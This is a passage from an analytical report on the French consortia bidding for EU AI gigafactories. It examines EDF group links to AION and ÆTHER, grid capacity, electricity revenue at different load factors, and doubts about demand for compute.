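An EDF subsidiary is a partner in ÆTHER, the other French consortium, though EDF itself is not listed. In July, SiPearl (2026) listed the subsidiary, ÉS Group (Électricité de Strasbourg), as an energy partner. ÉS is the main regional energy supplier in Alsace. Its chief executive, Marc Kugler, said that ÉS "supports the ÆTHER project" and would contribute expertise in low-carbon energy and electrification. Like EDF in AION, ÉS announced no supply contract, price or investment.

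ÆTHER plans two sites near Strasbourg with a combined 42 MW at first and another 40 MW within a year of opening. That total of 82 MW would still be less than the 120 MW of computing equipment that the EU tender requires in phase 2. ÆTHER hopes to reach more than 400 MW eventually if RTE can provide the power. It therefore depends on RTE at least as much as AION does.

ÉS had an obvious local reason to take part, and there is no evidence that EDF's head office planned to support both bids. Even so, if EuroHPC chooses either French consortium, a company in the EDF group will already be working with the winner. This is another reason to doubt that EDF joined AION mainly to secure the electricity sale.

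AION's members have little reason to object, because SiPearl and the energy services company Equans are also partners in AION and members of ÆTHER.

### Doubts about demand

Under an ordinary supply contract, EDF earns money only when the computers run. At €60 per MWh, a 100 MW data center would pay EDF about €42 million a year at a load factor of 80%, but less than €11 million at 20%. An allocation contract would protect EDF better because much of the payment is fixed. AION would carry more of the risk that its computers stand idle.

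Some potential bidders have become sceptical of the gigafactory business model. In a November 2026 report relayed by Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, three participants in the application process said the industry's early interest was fading. Industry experts interviewed for the report said the main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own AI models. EuroHPC requires gigafactories to divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, but the experts estimated current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running.

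Public money would cover only part of the gap. The EU and national governments can together pay up to 34% of the cost of the computing equipment, or at most 24% of the total investment if equipment makes up about 70% of it. The EU has also secured only about €1 billion of its promised €5 billion, and the rest depends on its 2028–2034 budget.

Interest had fallen before the tender opened. The Next Web reported in June that the number of interested companies had dropped from 70 to about 10, and that at least two consortia were reconsidering whether to bid. *Built for purpose*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that a European gigafactory is less likely to find one large AI developer to guarantee its use. It would need many smaller customers, and staff to help them train and use models. With many smaller customers, AION would probably take longer to fill its computing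 capacity, so EDF's electricity sales would grow more slowly.

A study that EDF supported also gives reason for caution about a full gigawatt. According to Révolution Énergétique, the study, for the data center lobby group France Datacenter, forecasts that servers in France will have a total capacity of 4.3 GW in 2035, with AI accounting for 30%. That is about 1.3 GW for AI. If AION reached 1 GW at the grid connection, its 850–900 MW of computing equipment would make up about two-thirds of France's AI capacity, unless the forecast is too low.

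It may well be too low, given SoftBank's plans and the 21 GW of grid connections that developers have reserved. Europe also has political reasons to want its own computing power. On 30 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the gigafactories could not be delayed further, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. She pointed out that the United States had restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June and that China had proposed export controls on model parameters in October. These are good reasons for governments to support the programme, but they do not show that companies will pay for enough computing time to keep a gigafactory busy.

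Weak demand is a much bigger problem for AION than for EDF. The consortium could be left with billions of euros' worth of idle chips, while EDF would lose some electricity sales and could look for other buyers. A data center may also go ahead without being chosen as an EU gigafactory. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that České Radiokomunikace is already building one near Prague and will run it even if its gigafactory bid fails. Opcore could do the same at Montereau and might still buy its electricity from EDF.
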